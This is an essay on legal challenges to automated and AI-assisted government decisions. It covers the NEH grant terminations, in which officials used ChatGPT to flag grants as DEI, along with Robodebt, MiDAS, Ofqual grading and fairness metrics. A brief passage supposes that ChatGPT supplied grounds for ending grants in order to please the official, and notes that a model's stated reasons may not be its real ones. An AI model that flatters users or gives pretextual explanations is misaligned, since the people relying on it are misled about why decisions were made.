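In early April 2025 the US government ended more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, that the National Endowment for the Humanities, a federal agency, had awarded to scholars, museums and other organisations. The endowment had never lost so many grants at once. Grantees and the associations that represent them brought two lawsuits, *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* and *The Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. A federal trial court, the Southern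 District of New York, combined them. Judge Colleen McMahon's *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how officials chose which grants to end.

Two men from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House office that President Trump created in 2025 to cut spending, took over the review. Neither had experience awarding grants. The endowment's staff had already rated grants by how closely they related to subjects the president had ordered agencies to stop funding, including diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). To find more grants to end, one of the DOGE officials pasted short descriptions of grants into ChatGPT with the same question each time: "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He asked for a yes or no followed by a brief explanation, all in under 120 characters. He never defined DEI and didn't know how ChatGPT interpreted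 the term. Neither man read the grant applications.

The procedure was uniform, but many of the answers made little sense. ChatGPT answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry persuaded American cities to rewrite their building codes. It also answered yes for repairs to a house in Albany, New York, on the ground that the project would celebrate Dutch colonial architecture and culture. McMahon said Albany's Dutch settlers "were most assuredly not a historically marginalized group".

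The official copied ChatGPT's answers into the lists that he and his colleague used to choose which grants to end. Nobody told the endowment's acting chairman that the explanations came from ChatGPT. He asked DOGE to spare any project whose explanation showed no link to DEI, but conceded in the same email that "it's your decision". The two officials refused. The government ended 1,057 grants solely because it had marked them as related to DEI, and ended the others because the previous administration had awarded them. Only about 40 of that administration's grants survived.

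The officials told the grantees none of this. One version of the termination letter said that the grant no longer served the agency's priorities and failed to comply with its terms, although DOGE had not determined whether any grantee had complied. The government therefore did not follow the rule it announced.

### What the court decided

On 7 May 2026 McMahon ruled for the grantees without a trial, because the important facts were not in dispute. She found the terminations unlawful on three grounds:

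- *Free speech*: the government violated the First Amendment by penalising projects for viewpoints it associated with DEI, and for their perceived association with the previous administration.
- *Equal protection*: it violated the Fifth Amendment by using race, ethnicity, national origin, religion, sex and sexual orientation to select grants.
- *Lack of authority*: Congress had given DOGE no power to choose which of the endowment's grants to end.

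She ordered the government to withdraw the termination letters and barred it from ending the same grants on the same grounds. Her order did not require it to pay the money immediately.

McMahon did not decide whether the terminations were arbitrary under the Administrative Procedure Act. In 2025 the Supreme Court had issued two emergency orders suggesting that at least some claims of this kind belong in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears claims for money against the government. The grantees who had brought the statutory claims accepted that these orders appeared to block those claims, but reserved the right to raise the issue on appeal. McMahon left the question open because they had already won on other grounds and the claims would have gained them nothing more. Her ruling is therefore not a precedent on arbitrariness review, and as a trial court decision it does not bind other judges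 anyway.

Some of McMahon's reasoning comes close to the *State Farm* test. The government quoted Justice Rehnquist's separate opinion in that case, which said that a change of administration is a reasonable basis for reappraising a programme. McMahon pointed out that Rehnquist had added a condition, that the agency must stay "within the bounds established by Congress". Congress had told the endowment to support work reflecting the diversity of American culture, so the officials had penalised the projects for something Congress wanted to favour.

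She also held that the terminations would fail even the most lenient constitutional test, which requires only that a classification be rationally related to a legitimate aim. The government said it wanted to reward merit and reduce waste. But concerning Black history doesn't make a project wasteful, and the officials had not compared the merits of any projects.

The court would have known little of this if it had accepted the government's first account. In arbitrariness review, judges consider the reasons an agency had when it acted, not reasons its lawyers thought of later. The government initially produced 27 documents, none of which explained how it had selected the grants. After McMahon ordered it to complete the record, it produced about 3,700 more, which revealed the use of ChatGPT.

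### A uniform procedure on trial

The government argued that if anyone had classified grants by viewpoint, it was ChatGPT. McMahon rejected this argument. The officials had chosen the tool, written the question and adopted the answers, and the government couldn't identify a single grant that the official had spared because he disagreed with ChatGPT's explanation. She held that when the government adopts AI classifications as part of its official actions, they count as the government's own under the Constitution.

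Uniformity helped the grantees. McMahon could let them sue as a group only if one ruling could settle a question central to all their claims. The government argued that a court would have to examine each grant to see whether it really related to DEI. McMahon disagreed, because the same people had put all the grants through the same process within a few days, and the grantees lost any grant marked as DEI whether or not the label was correct. If dozens of officials had each decided a few cases using their own judgment, the grantees would have found it much harder to sue together. A company whose product has the same design defect in every copy is in a similar position to the government.

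Asking the same question about each project did not ensure that similar projects were treated alike. One project would have held discussions about Chinese American veterans' service in several wars. Another would have brought together veterans and other people in West Texas to discuss literature about war. ChatGPT answered yes for the first and no for the second, explaining that the second "focuses on veterans", although the first did too. McMahon concluded that the government had treated them differently because of the veterans' ethnicity. An official could call this consistent only by treating ethnicity as a relevant difference, which the Constitution did not allow.

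The case is nevertheless a poor test of the claim that a consistent, well-meant rule is enough to justify harm. The officials set out to remove a viewpoint they disliked and selected projects by protected characteristics, so they did not meet the condition of non-malice. The ruling establishes only that a uniform procedure doesn't make a decision lawful if it was made for forbidden reasons.

A better test would be an agency that needs to save money and has nothing against any of its grantees. Suppose it asks ChatGPT whether each project is "important", without defining the word or reading the applications, and ends every grant that gets a no. The agency would have trouble showing, as *State Farm* requires, that it had considered the purposes Congress set for the grants, or that a one-line answer was connected to the facts about a project. But McMahon left this kind of argument undecided.

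### Can reasons for trusting a model be enough?

*Machine Rulemaking* imagines several agencies that use AI much more carefully than DOGE did. In one example, a financial regulator's learned model flags companies that make short-term loans of securities as unusually likely to break the rules. The regulator finds the same pattern in its own enforcement records and requires these companies to disclose more. This use of AI raises no new legal problem, because officials can state the reason for the rule and a court can check it.

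In another example, a model predicts that drugs taken by mouth are very likely to harm children if they have a certain chemical structure and contain certain ingredients. The drug regulator's historical data don't confirm this, but the model has predicted side effects well in the past, so the regulator demands extra tests for any drug with all three features. The regulator can explain why it trusts the model, but not why these drugs would be dangerous.

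Cary Coglianese and David Lehr argue that an agency can satisfy a court with evidence about how it designed, trained and tested a model, since the law has never required judges to look inside officials' minds. *Machine Rulemaking* accepts that an agency could probably pass review this way, but doubts that the review would achieve much. A judge can consider whether a model of a whale population makes sensible assumptions about killer whale attacks, but is less well placed to choose between two optimisation algorithms.

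A carefully designed model can also produce bad decisions. Amazon spent years on a model for choosing job applicants, and tried to correct it when it began marking down CVs that contained the word "women's". The company eventually gave up because it couldn't guarantee that the model would not discriminate in other ways. *Machine Rulemaking* therefore favours more scrutiny after a rule is in force, when faults that testing missed may appear.

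The note applies the same worry to the factors that Congress tells an agency to consider. If there are three, the agency can feed data on all of them into a model that puts 99.99% of its weight on two. The agency could detect this by changing the third factor in thousands of records and checking whether the predictions change, although the note says that nobody could know. If they never change, the agency has not really considered that factor, however complete its data. But this test measures how much a factor influences the model, and can't explain why a combination of ingredients would harm a child.

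### Stated reasons and real ones

Many systems can now produce explanations of their own. The Regulatory Review's *AI as "Arbitrary" Intelligence* (2026) warns that the reason a model gives may not be the one that produced its answer, and compares this to an official's use of a pretext. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court rejected a contrived reason for adding a citizenship question to the census. With AI, an agency could give a false reason without anyone lying. In the grants case, McMahon thought ChatGPT might have inferred that the official wanted grounds for ending grants and supplied them to please him.

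Courts struggle to find out why officials really acted, so they focus on whether the agency followed a sound procedure. The Regulatory Review questions whether they should extend this compromise to AI. Agencies have to rely on people, but they don't have to use a model. Officials also take an oath and have legal protection if they report wrongdoing, and transparency laws discourage them from misrepresenting their work.

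These are good reasons for caution, but software can also leave better evidence than a person does. The grantees could quote the exact question the official asked ChatGPT and the explanation it generated for each project. Two officials who had talked the grants over might have left no record. The grantees could use this evidence only because a court forced the government to hand it over.

Agencies that buy their AI from private companies may not have such evidence. The Regulatory Review points out that vendors often keep their training data secret. It adds that these data may include racist remarks from social media, in which case an agency using the model would be considering race "in some respect". But the training data alone don't show this, because a model that learned from racist posts may still give the same answer whatever an applicant's race. Evidence that its answers change with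 race would be much stronger.

Buying a model creates another difficulty under *FCC v. Fox*, which requires an agency to show that it knows it is changing policy. If the vendor updates the model, similar applications may get different answers before and after the update. The agency would then have changed its policy in effect, perhaps without noticing, so it would be unwise to accept updates without testing them on old cases.

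### When should judges look harder?

Gilbert Orbea and Emily Froude of Democracy Forward, a legal advocacy group, suggest in *Determining the Reasonableness of Regulating with AI* that judges should be more suspicious of some uses of AI than others. Judges would consider together how many value judgements Congress has left to the agency, what work the AI does, and whether the decision affects people's rights or safety. Orbea and Froude would worry little about an expert who uses AI to summarise documents, and much more about an agency that gives a model the public's comments and asks it to draft a rule.

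Courts tend to defer more to an agency when Congress has given it broad discretion. Orbea and Froude's first factor partly reverses this approach, because they argue that broad discretion brings a duty to take greater care. They give the example of deciding where to house pregnant teenagers who have entered the country without their parents. Officials have to weigh the girls' health care against how restrictive a shelter should be and how quickly to release them to relatives. A model might help estimate the consequences, but Congress gave the choice between them to officials.

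It can be hard to tell what part the AI played in a decision. The DOGE official testified that ChatGPT's answers were only an "intermediary step", which makes his use of it sound harmless. A court can test such a description by counting how often officials overruled the system. If they never did, the system made the decision in practice.

### When arbitrary choices are rational

The legal scholars Jacob Gersen and Adrian Vermeule think courts should ask less of agencies. In *Thin Rationality Review* (2016), they argue that a rational agency will sometimes have good reason to decide inaccurately or even arbitrarily, because time, information and money are limited. Suppose an agency has to choose between two wordings for a warning label, and its experts are evenly divided. A study would cost $2 million, but the better wording would prevent at most $500,000 worth of harm. The agency could reasonably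 skip the study and toss a coin, even though it would then have no reason to prefer the wording it chose.

This argument supports the drug regulator in the earlier example. If the regulator has good evidence that its model is usually right, and children might be harmed during the years it would take to find out why, it can reasonably act on a prediction it doesn't understand. But Gersen and Vermeule still require an agency to have a reason for its decision. An operator can't meet that requirement just by saying that its method was consistent and that it meant no harm.

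Even a lenient court could ask why the DOGE officials skipped quick checks. ChatGPT's explanations were so short that one person could have read them all in an afternoon, and an attentive reader would have noticed the plastics industry and the Dutch house. Defining DEI in the question would have taken a few minutes. A defender of DOGE might say that it had to hurry because an executive order had told agencies to review their grants within 30 days, but both steps would have fit within that deadline.

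If the government had only wanted to save money, it could have used a lottery to choose which grants to cut. A lottery would have been more arbitrary in the everyday sense than asking ChatGPT the same question about each grant, but it would not have singled out anyone's viewpoint or ethnicity. The government would still have needed authority from Congress and a reason for leaving the choice to chance when it could have read the applications.

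## Must a public body depart from its rule in an unusual case?

An agency can have good reasons for a rule and still get a bad result by applying it to someone its makers did not foresee. Officials who make an exception may favour people they like or people who are good at complaining, but if they refuse, they may ignore the one fact that matters. American and English courts have mostly decided what officials must be willing to hear, and have less often required them to make an exception.

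### The disability grid

To qualify for disability benefits, an American must be unable to do her old job or any other kind of work that exists in the national economy. Vocational experts used to testify about which jobs each claimant could do, but critics said the experts treated similar claimants differently. In 1978, the government replaced most of this testimony with a grid. An official classifies the claimant by physical ability, age, education and work experience, then uses the grid to determine whether enough suitable jobs exist.

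Carmen Campbell, a former hotel maid with a bad back, applied in 1979. An administrative law judge, who hears cases within the agency, found that the 52-year-old could still do "light work". He looked her up in the grid and refused her claim. In *Heckler v. Campbell* (1983), the US Supreme Court upheld the use of the grid. It reasoned that what Campbell could lift was a question about her, but how many light jobs existed was the same question for everyone, so the agency could answer it once. Several safeguards made this acceptable:

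- The agency had settled the general facts by making a public regulation, a process that gave people a fair chance to test them.
- Each claimant could have a fresh hearing about her own abilities.
- She could offer evidence that the grid did not fit her, and the judge could not apply it if it described her inaccurately.
- Judges were not to apply the age bands mechanically in borderline cases.

These safeguards did little for Campbell. Light work meant sometimes lifting up to 20 pounds, and one doctor had reported that she could lift no more than 10. She had no lawyer and spoke limited English. She told the judge at her hearing that she couldn't lift things, but he never asked how much she could manage. Justice Brennan accepted the grid but criticised the hearing, because judges had a duty to look for facts that might take a claimant outside the grid. The agency later found Campbell disabled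 from January 1981, partly because of emotional problems that the first hearing had not explored. The later finding shows how easily the hearing judge could have missed an unusual case, though it doesn't prove that his decision was wrong when he made it.

### Shutting one's ears

In English law, a public body *fetters its discretion* if Parliament has given it a choice and it follows a rule so rigidly that it stops considering individual cases. In *British Oxygen Co Ltd v Minister of Technology* (1970), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, considered a government scheme that could pay businesses 20% of the cost of new equipment. Officials refused to pay for any item costing less than £25. British Oxygen had spent over £4 million on gas cylinders costing about £20 each, so the rule could cost it about £800,000.

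Lord Reid saw no objection to a policy "so precise that it could well be called a rule", as long as officials listened to anyone with something new to say. They did not have to hold an oral hearing. They had carefully considered the company's arguments, so they were free to reject them.

The company had a good case for an exception. A price floor presumably saves officials from processing trivial claims, and a £4 million purchase is not trivial. But the court left the decision to the ministry, which had to consider making an exception but was not required to make one.

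An automated system can easily breach even this modest duty. A web form with fixed boxes gives people nowhere to enter a fact its designers didn't anticipate. If no official reads anything else, the public body is refusing to listen, however sensible its rule. Officials could comply without great expense by reading written objections, as long as they had the power to change the result.

### When someone else gets an exception

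Making an exception for one person invites others to ask for the same. In 2008 the Office of Fair Trading, a British competition regulator, accused several companies of fixing tobacco prices. Gallaher and TM Retail were among those that admitted it in return for lower penalties. An official mistakenly assured TM Retail that it would benefit if another company appealed and won. Six companies won appeals, and the regulator repaid TM Retail's penalty but not Gallaher's.

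In *R (Gallaher Group Ltd) v Competition and Markets Authority* (2018), the UK Supreme Court ruled against Gallaher. It held that domestic administrative law has no distinct principle of equal treatment, and that consistency is generally desirable but not an absolute rule. The test was whether the regulator had acted rationally. TM Retail had relied on the regulator's assurance and would probably have won permission to appeal late if the regulator had broken it. Gallaher had knowingly taken the risk that others would appeal successfully.

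Lord Sumption, in a passage quoted in Administrative Law Matters' *"Unfairness" in Administrative Law*, observed that requiring people to be treated equally unless there is a reason not to still leaves open what counts as a valid reason. Westen made a similar point about treating like cases alike. Public Law for Everyone's *Consistency as a free-standing principle of administrative law?* (2018) finds a tension in the ruling. The judge who gave the leading judgment resisted a general principle of equal treatment, partly because judges may be badly placed to assess reasons for treating people differently, but then confidently assessed the regulator's reasons.

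The ruling does not let public bodies ignore their own policies. In *A Duty of Consistency?*, Wilberg (2020) distinguishes a duty to follow announced policy, which is close to rule conformity, from a duty to decide individual cases consistently, which is close to like treatment. She argues that the court rejected only the second. Judges can read a published policy and check whether officials followed it, but to compare two cases they must decide which differences matter, which comes close to making the decision themselves. Officials may still depart from an announced policy when they have a good reason.

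### Robodebt

From July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government used an automated system called Robodebt to recover welfare payments it thought it had overpaid. The law based benefits on what a person earned in each fortnight, but employers reported earnings to the tax office for longer periods, often a whole year. Unless the department accepted other evidence from the recipient, the system divided the employer's figure evenly among the fortnights and treated the result as the person's income for each one.

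In an invented example, the full benefit is $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $100. A woman earns $1,600 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job. She claims benefits for the other half and truthfully reports no income. Her employer reports $20,800 for the year, which averages $800 over 26 fortnights.

| Each fortnight | Working (13 fortnights) | On benefits (13 fortnights) |
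|---|---|---|
| Actual income | $1,600 | $0 |
| Averaged income | $800 | $800 |
| Benefit paid | none | $500 |
| Benefit due on averaged income | none claimed | $150 |
| Alleged overpayment | none | $350 |

The alleged debt is 13 × $350 = $4,550, and Robodebt's 10% penalty raises it to $5,005. She owes nothing.

Suppose a man earned $800 in every fortnight and falsely reported no income for the second half of the year. He received the same benefits and does owe $4,550. Both people earned the same amount over the year, so averaging gives them the same debt. The calculation is repeatable, but it treats unlike cases alike. The error also tends to disadvantage recipients, because people usually claim benefits in the part of the year when they earn least.

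The woman's case was typical. Few recipients with earnings had a stable income over the year, according to an article on Austaxpolicy by a researcher who analysed official data for a royal commission on the scheme. The share with a stable income was under 3% for people on youth payments and at most 10% for any group. An exception for unusual cases would therefore have had to cover nearly everyone with earnings.

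The commission's report, reproduced at length in barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), describes how hard it was to object. Officials had previously checked about 20,000 files a year and asked employers for details where necessary. From September 2016 the department sent 20,000 notifications a week and left recipients to find the evidence. Some needed payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep them for six months. Staff deliberately left the compliance division's phone number off the letters, and the debt notices did not explain the calculation. One of the government's lawyers defended averaging as a last resort for people who did not provide their income, but pilots had shown that only about 40% made contact.

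The government conceded in a 2019 test case that the scheme was unlawful. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the Federal Court of Australia declared that debts based only on averaging were invalid. The government had claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million. It agreed to refund the money and pay another A$112 million. Justice Murphy thought the claimants' negligence case was weak, but said they had good prospects of recovering money that the government had no right to keep.

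Murphy also saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful, and preferred to call it a "stuff-up". The royal commission later found that government lawyers had raised doubts about averaging in 2014, and that the proposal sent to cabinet falsely said how officials assessed income would not change. In June 2026 a judge approved a further A$475 million for about 125,000 people, bringing the scheme's total cost to the government above A$2.4 billion, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* says the payments are due before the end of the year.

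The software sometimes misapplied the rule, as when it counted earnings twice because it failed to match an employer's name. But the main fault was the rule itself, and the errors went uncorrected because people had no workable way to contest it. The officials in British Oxygen could choose how to use their discretion, but the Australian department had no discretion to replace actual income with an average, so it needed to abandon the rule rather than make exceptions to it.

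### Fraud by default in Michigan

Michigan's unemployment agency made a similar mistake, but its accusations were more serious. Between 2013 and 2015, its MiDAS software compared what claimants reported with employers' records. It too spread earnings evenly across the weeks of a quarter, so a person who had worked for only part of the quarter could appear to have hidden income. The software then sent a questionnaire, often to an online account the person no longer used. Anyone who did not reply within ten days could receive an automatic finding of fraud, with a penalty of up to four times the money in dispute.

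The agency accused about 40,000 people. The state reviewed some 22,000 findings that the software had made without human involvement and concluded that 93% were wrong. In 2022 Michigan's supreme court allowed victims to seek damages for a violation of their right to due process under the state constitution, and the state agreed to pay $20 million.

The rule was at fault because neither a mismatch in the records nor an unanswered questionnaire shows that someone meant to deceive. The agency also gave people too little chance to contest a finding, since many learned of it only when the state took their wages or tax refunds. Applying the rule more evenly would have solved neither problem.

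### Home care in Arkansas

Until 2016, nurses in Arkansas used their own judgement to decide how many hours of home care the state should give a disabled person. The state then told them to complete a long questionnaire, and an algorithm used some of the answers to place each person in a tier with a fixed number of hours. The change affected thousands of people. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and needed help to get out of bed, went from 56 hours a week to 32, and her nurse could not change the result.

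Colin Lecher reported in The Verge in 2018 that an assessor had recorded an amputee as having no foot problems, because the foot was gone. A nurse with discretion would have seen that this answer should not reduce the person's care.

The system had all three kinds of fault. The software did not code cerebral palsy correctly, so hundreds of people got the wrong hours even under the state's own rule. The rule made no allowance for needs that the tiers missed. And a federal judge found in 2016 that the state's letters did not adequately explain the cuts, so people could not contest them properly. But the state court that struck down the system in 2018 did so because the state had not given the public proper notice of the change and a chance to comment. The American disability grid had survived partly because it had gone through public notice and comment.

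### Grades without exams

In 2020 the pandemic forced England to cancel its A-levels, the exams that decide most university places. Teachers proposed a grade for each student and ranked the students in each subject. Ofqual, the exam regulator, feared teachers would be too generous. For larger classes, its model did not use the proposed grades. It predicted the spread of grades at each school from the school's recent results, adjusted for how well its current students had done in earlier exams. It then assigned those grades to students in rank order.

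Suppose the model predicted that no one in a school's physics class of 20 would get an A*, the highest grade. The best student would get an A at most, even if she was the strongest physicist the school had ever taught. Her own work could not change this, because the model used it only to rank her against her classmates.

On results day, 13 August, students learned that the model had lowered about 39% of the grades teachers had proposed for roughly 700,000 A-level entries. Only schools could appeal, and a school could not simply argue that one student deserved better. Four days later, after protests and threats of legal action, the government let students keep the teacher's grade if it was higher, so no court ruled on the model.

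Ofqual mostly applied its rule as announced. The rule was at fault because it was designed to get the national spread of grades right and could not identify an exceptional student. The appeals system was also at fault because it gave such a student no way to point out that she was exceptional.

### Decisions made only by computers

The European Union has made the chance to object a general right. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if these have legal or similarly significant effects. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises such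 decisions must contain suitable safeguards.

An organisation might try to avoid Article 22 by having a person approve whatever the computer recommends. Ofqual maintained that its model did not make automated decisions in this sense. The EU's Court of Justice made this argument harder to sustain in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA produced a score for her. SCHUFA said it only supplied scores and lenders made the decisions. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the woman would have had no effective protection, because the lender did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA denied having decided anything.

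The right to contest a decision is of little use to someone who doesn't know how it was made. In February 2025 the court ruled on a case in which a mobile phone company had refused an Austrian woman a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. It held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how her data had led to the result. Giving her a complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be. If Dun & Bradstreet claimed that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, a regulator or court would have to weigh its interests against hers.

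An explanation of this kind would have exposed most Robodebt errors immediately. If the woman in the example had read "We calculated your debt as if you earned $800 in every fortnight", she would have known exactly what was wrong. Australia's Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended similar protections for automated government decisions, including a clear path to review, a plain-language account of how the process works, and access to the algorithms for independent experts. But the EU rules do not guarantee anyone an exception. Like Lord Reid's test, they mostly require the decision-maker to listen to the person.

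### Exceptions without favouritism

Defenders of strict rules can find support in these cases. The American government adopted its grid because human experts had been inconsistent. TM Retail got its money back because an official made an unwise promise. When England returned to teachers' grades, students with strict teachers lost out to students with generous ones, and the share of A-levels graded A or A* rose from about a quarter the year before to about 38%.

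A public body can make exceptions without leaving them to an official's mood. Carter, in *Public and regulatory*, reads *Gallaher* as requiring public bodies to treat cases uniformly unless there is a valid reason not to, with courts checking that the reason is rational. A reason that justifies one exception applies to everyone in the same position, so an official who cancels a woman's debt because her payslips end in December must do the same for anyone else whose payslips show the same thing. Officials can record their reasons, and auditors can check whether some groups get exceptions more often than others with similar evidence. If the same reason keeps coming up, the public body should change the rule.

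A public body should examine its reason for an exception as carefully as it examines the rule. Ofqual relied on teachers' grades for very small classes because past results from a few students are a poor guide. No official meant to favour private schools, but they tend to have smaller classes. Under the model, their share of A and A* grades rose by 4.7 percentage points, compared with 2 points at comprehensive schools, which most students attend.

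Exceptions can also create new mistakes. Suppose a rule produces 500 wrong decisions in 10,000 cases. A thousand people ask for a review, including 400 of the 500 whose decisions were wrong. If officials correct 320 of the errors and wrongly reverse 30 sound decisions, the number of wrong decisions falls from 500 to 210. Reviews would stop reducing errors only if officials wrongly reversed at least 320 of the 600 sound decisions they reviewed.

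In the calculation, 100 people are also left with a wrong decision because they never asked. Some of them are probably like Campbell, who didn't know which facts would help. A public body that waits for objections will therefore favour people who are confident and well advised, even if its officials are fair. Brennan's duty to inquire is better, and software can help officials meet it. Robodebt's designers could have flagged everyone who had claimed benefits for only part of a year and sent those files to an official before demanding any money. The number of flags would also have been a sign that the rule itself was wrong.

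## Is a rule fair if it treats similar people similarly?

An official who makes an exception for one person has to decide who else is in the same position. Computer scientists have tried to make that judgement precise enough to build into software. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011), the best-known attempt, expresses the principle of treating like cases alike as an inequality. A rule that satisfies this inequality has *individual fairness*.

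### A formula for like treatment

The inequality compares two distances. The first is how much two people, *x* and *y*, differ for the purpose of the decision. Write this as *d(x, y)*, where 0 means no relevant difference and 1 means the largest possible one. The second is how differently the rule treats them. A rule *M* may leave something to chance, so *M(x)* stands for the probabilities of each outcome for *x*, and *D(M(x), M(y))* is the difference between the two sets of probabilities. If the answer can only be yes or no, this is simply the gap between the two people's chances of a yes. The rule is individually fair if, for every pair of people,

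*D(M(x), M(y))* ≤ *d(x, y)*.

In *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?* (2021), the philosopher Will Fleisher describes two college applicants from the same school with similar grades and test scores, one of whom comes from a less wealthy family. If wealth should not matter, they might be 0.01 apart on the similarity measure. A model trained on past admissions gives the wealthier applicant a 90% chance of a place and the other 70%. That gap of 0.2 is 20 times what the formula allows.

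An ordinary cut-off violates the formula too. Suppose a lender approves everyone who scores at least 600. Ana scores 605 and Ben scores 595, and a regulator has decided that people with scores this close are 0.1 apart. Ana's chance of a loan is 1 and Ben's is 0, so the gap is 1, but the formula allows a gap of at most 0.1. The lender applies the rule consistently and exactly as announced, but the rule is not individually fair.

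Moving the cut-off would only create the same problem for other people. A rule with two possible outcomes that leaves nothing to chance can satisfy the formula only by giving the same answer to any two people less than 1 apart. To treat such people differently, the lender has to raise the chance of approval gradually as scores rise. If Ana's chance is 55% and Ben's is 45%, the rule satisfies the formula.

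Ben might not think this much of an improvement. If the lender makes a separate random draw for each applicant, the two will get different answers about half the time. Using the same random number for both reduces this to 10%, but the lender is still deciding by lottery. The formula limits differences in people's chances by making decisions somewhat less repeatable.

Fleisher notes that Johnson and Jordan's formal version of the precept also forbids sharp cut-offs, such as a minimum age for driving. Few people would prefer a lottery to decide which teenagers may drive, because an age limit is easy to check and hard for officials to abuse. A lender that already holds a detailed score for every applicant has less justification for a sharp cut-off.

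### Who decides how similar people are?

The formula doesn't constrain a decision rule until someone chooses the distances between people. If every two people are 1 apart, every rule passes, including one that refuses loans to left-handed people. Setting every distance to 0 allows only rules that give everyone the same chances. *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness* (2023) argues that individual fairness is a very weak requirement for some choices of distance. Westen's complaint that equality is empty without a further standard therefore also applies to the mathematical version.

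Dwork and colleagues were aware of the difficulty and wanted someone other than the lender to set the distances. They expected a regulator to impose them or a civil rights organisation to propose them, and wanted them to be public and open to revision. The lender could then choose the rule that best suited its business from those that satisfied the formula, and a computer could find that rule efficiently.

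This arrangement lets an outsider check the lender's rule without trusting the lender's motives. Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues argue in *What's Individual About Individual Fairness?* that any failure of individual fairness should produce finite evidence of it. Under Dwork's formula, one pair of applicants is enough, provided that the complainant can find out each applicant's chance of approval and the distance between the two.

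Other researchers have tried to learn the distances by asking people how similar various applicants are. Fleisher warns that this could build human prejudice into the measure. Averaging many answers removes random mistakes, but not a bias that most of the judges share. If they all slightly underrate applicants from historically black colleges, the bias will remain in the average even if a thousand more of them are asked.

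He also describes two universities that use race in admissions. At the first, a model has learned to prefer white applicants. Its predictions of success are accurate because racism on campus and in the job market holds black students back. The second adds points to black applicants' test scores to allow for possible bias in the test and unequal access to coaching. It might treat a black applicant who scores 1250 as similar to a white applicant who scores 1400. Either university could define distances between applicants so that it treats similar people similarly. To object to the first and accept the second, a critic needs a view about which uses of race are fair, which the formula doesn't provide.

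Fleisher argues that when a decision involves values that people cannot measure on a common scale, no single number can represent how similar two applicants are. For example, an admissions tutor may be unable to say whether a gifted violinist or a gifted physicist deserves a place more. One extra mark for the physicist usually wouldn't settle the matter, as it would if the two were exactly equal.

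Even a perfect measure of how similar people are would not guarantee fairness. Fleisher imagines a program that recommends rejecting everyone who applies to a college. Similar applicants get similar treatment, but those who could have done well there have good reason to complain. In another of his examples, the designers of a crime-risk score raise everybody's score by the same large amount for no reason.

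Two reviewers suggested that these decisions might be unjust without being *unfair*. Fleisher replies that fairness usually requires a decision-maker to be able to justify how it treats each person. The choice of word makes little difference to an operator who relies on consistency, because the rejected applicants were harmed without good reason either way. Fleisher would keep individual fairness as one of several checks, alongside comparisons between groups.

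### Do individuals and groups need different rules?

*Group fairness* compares statistics for whole groups, such as the shares of men and women whom a lender approves. If the shares are equal, the rule has *statistical parity*. Dwork and colleagues thought statistical parity was not enough by itself. A college could choose white applicants carefully and black applicants at random, and still admit the same share of each group. This would be unfair to each hard-working black applicant it rejected.

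Many researchers assume that fairness to individuals conflicts with fairness to groups, and try to trade one off against the other. *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (Binns, 2019) argues that this assumption rests on a misconception, and that egalitarian theories of fairness can support both.

Dwork and colleagues gave this view some support by proving that individual fairness guarantees near-equal outcomes for two groups when the groups as a whole are close under the chosen measure of similarity. Suppose black applicants' scores follow the same pattern as white applicants' scores but are 150 points lower. If the university treats a black applicant's 1250 as equivalent to a white applicant's 1400, the groups coincide, and any individually fair rule will admit them at the same rate. If it takes the scores at face value, equal admission rates may require it to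 treat applicants with similar scores differently. Much of the conflict is therefore a disagreement about what the scores mean, though it can remain for someone who believes both that the scores are accurate and that the groups should do equally well.

### Equally accurate and unequally wrong

Measures of group fairness also conflict with one another. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica investigated COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. Among defendants who did not reoffend, black people were nearly twice as likely as white people to have a high-risk score. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that a high-risk score was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both could be right. Her argument uses four quantities:

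- *p*, the *base rate*, is the share of a group who reoffend.
- *PPV*, the *positive predictive value*, is the share of people marked high-risk who reoffend.
- *FNR*, the *false negative rate*, is the share of reoffenders whom the program fails to mark.
- *FPR*, the *false positive rate*, is the share of people who do not reoffend but whom it marks anyway.

In a group of *N* people, the program correctly marks *Np*(1 − *FNR*). For each correct mark, there are (1 − *PPV*)/*PPV* mistaken ones. Multiplying these gives the number of people it marks by mistake, and dividing by *N*(1 − *p*), the number who do not reoffend, gives

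*FPR* = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *PPV*)/*PPV* × (1 − *FNR*).

If two groups have the same *PPV* and *FNR* but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. The table shows this for two invented groups of 2,000 people each, with base rates of 0.5 and 0.2. Both groups have a *PPV* of 0.8 and an *FNR* of 0.3.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 1,000 | 400 |
| Do not reoffend | 1,000 | 1,600 |
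| Correctly marked high-risk | 700 | 280 |
| Wrongly marked high-risk | 175 | 70 |
| Marked people who reoffend (*PPV*) | 80% | 80% |
| Reoffenders missed (*FNR*) | 30% | 30% |
| Non-reoffenders marked (*FPR*) | 17.5% | 4.4% |

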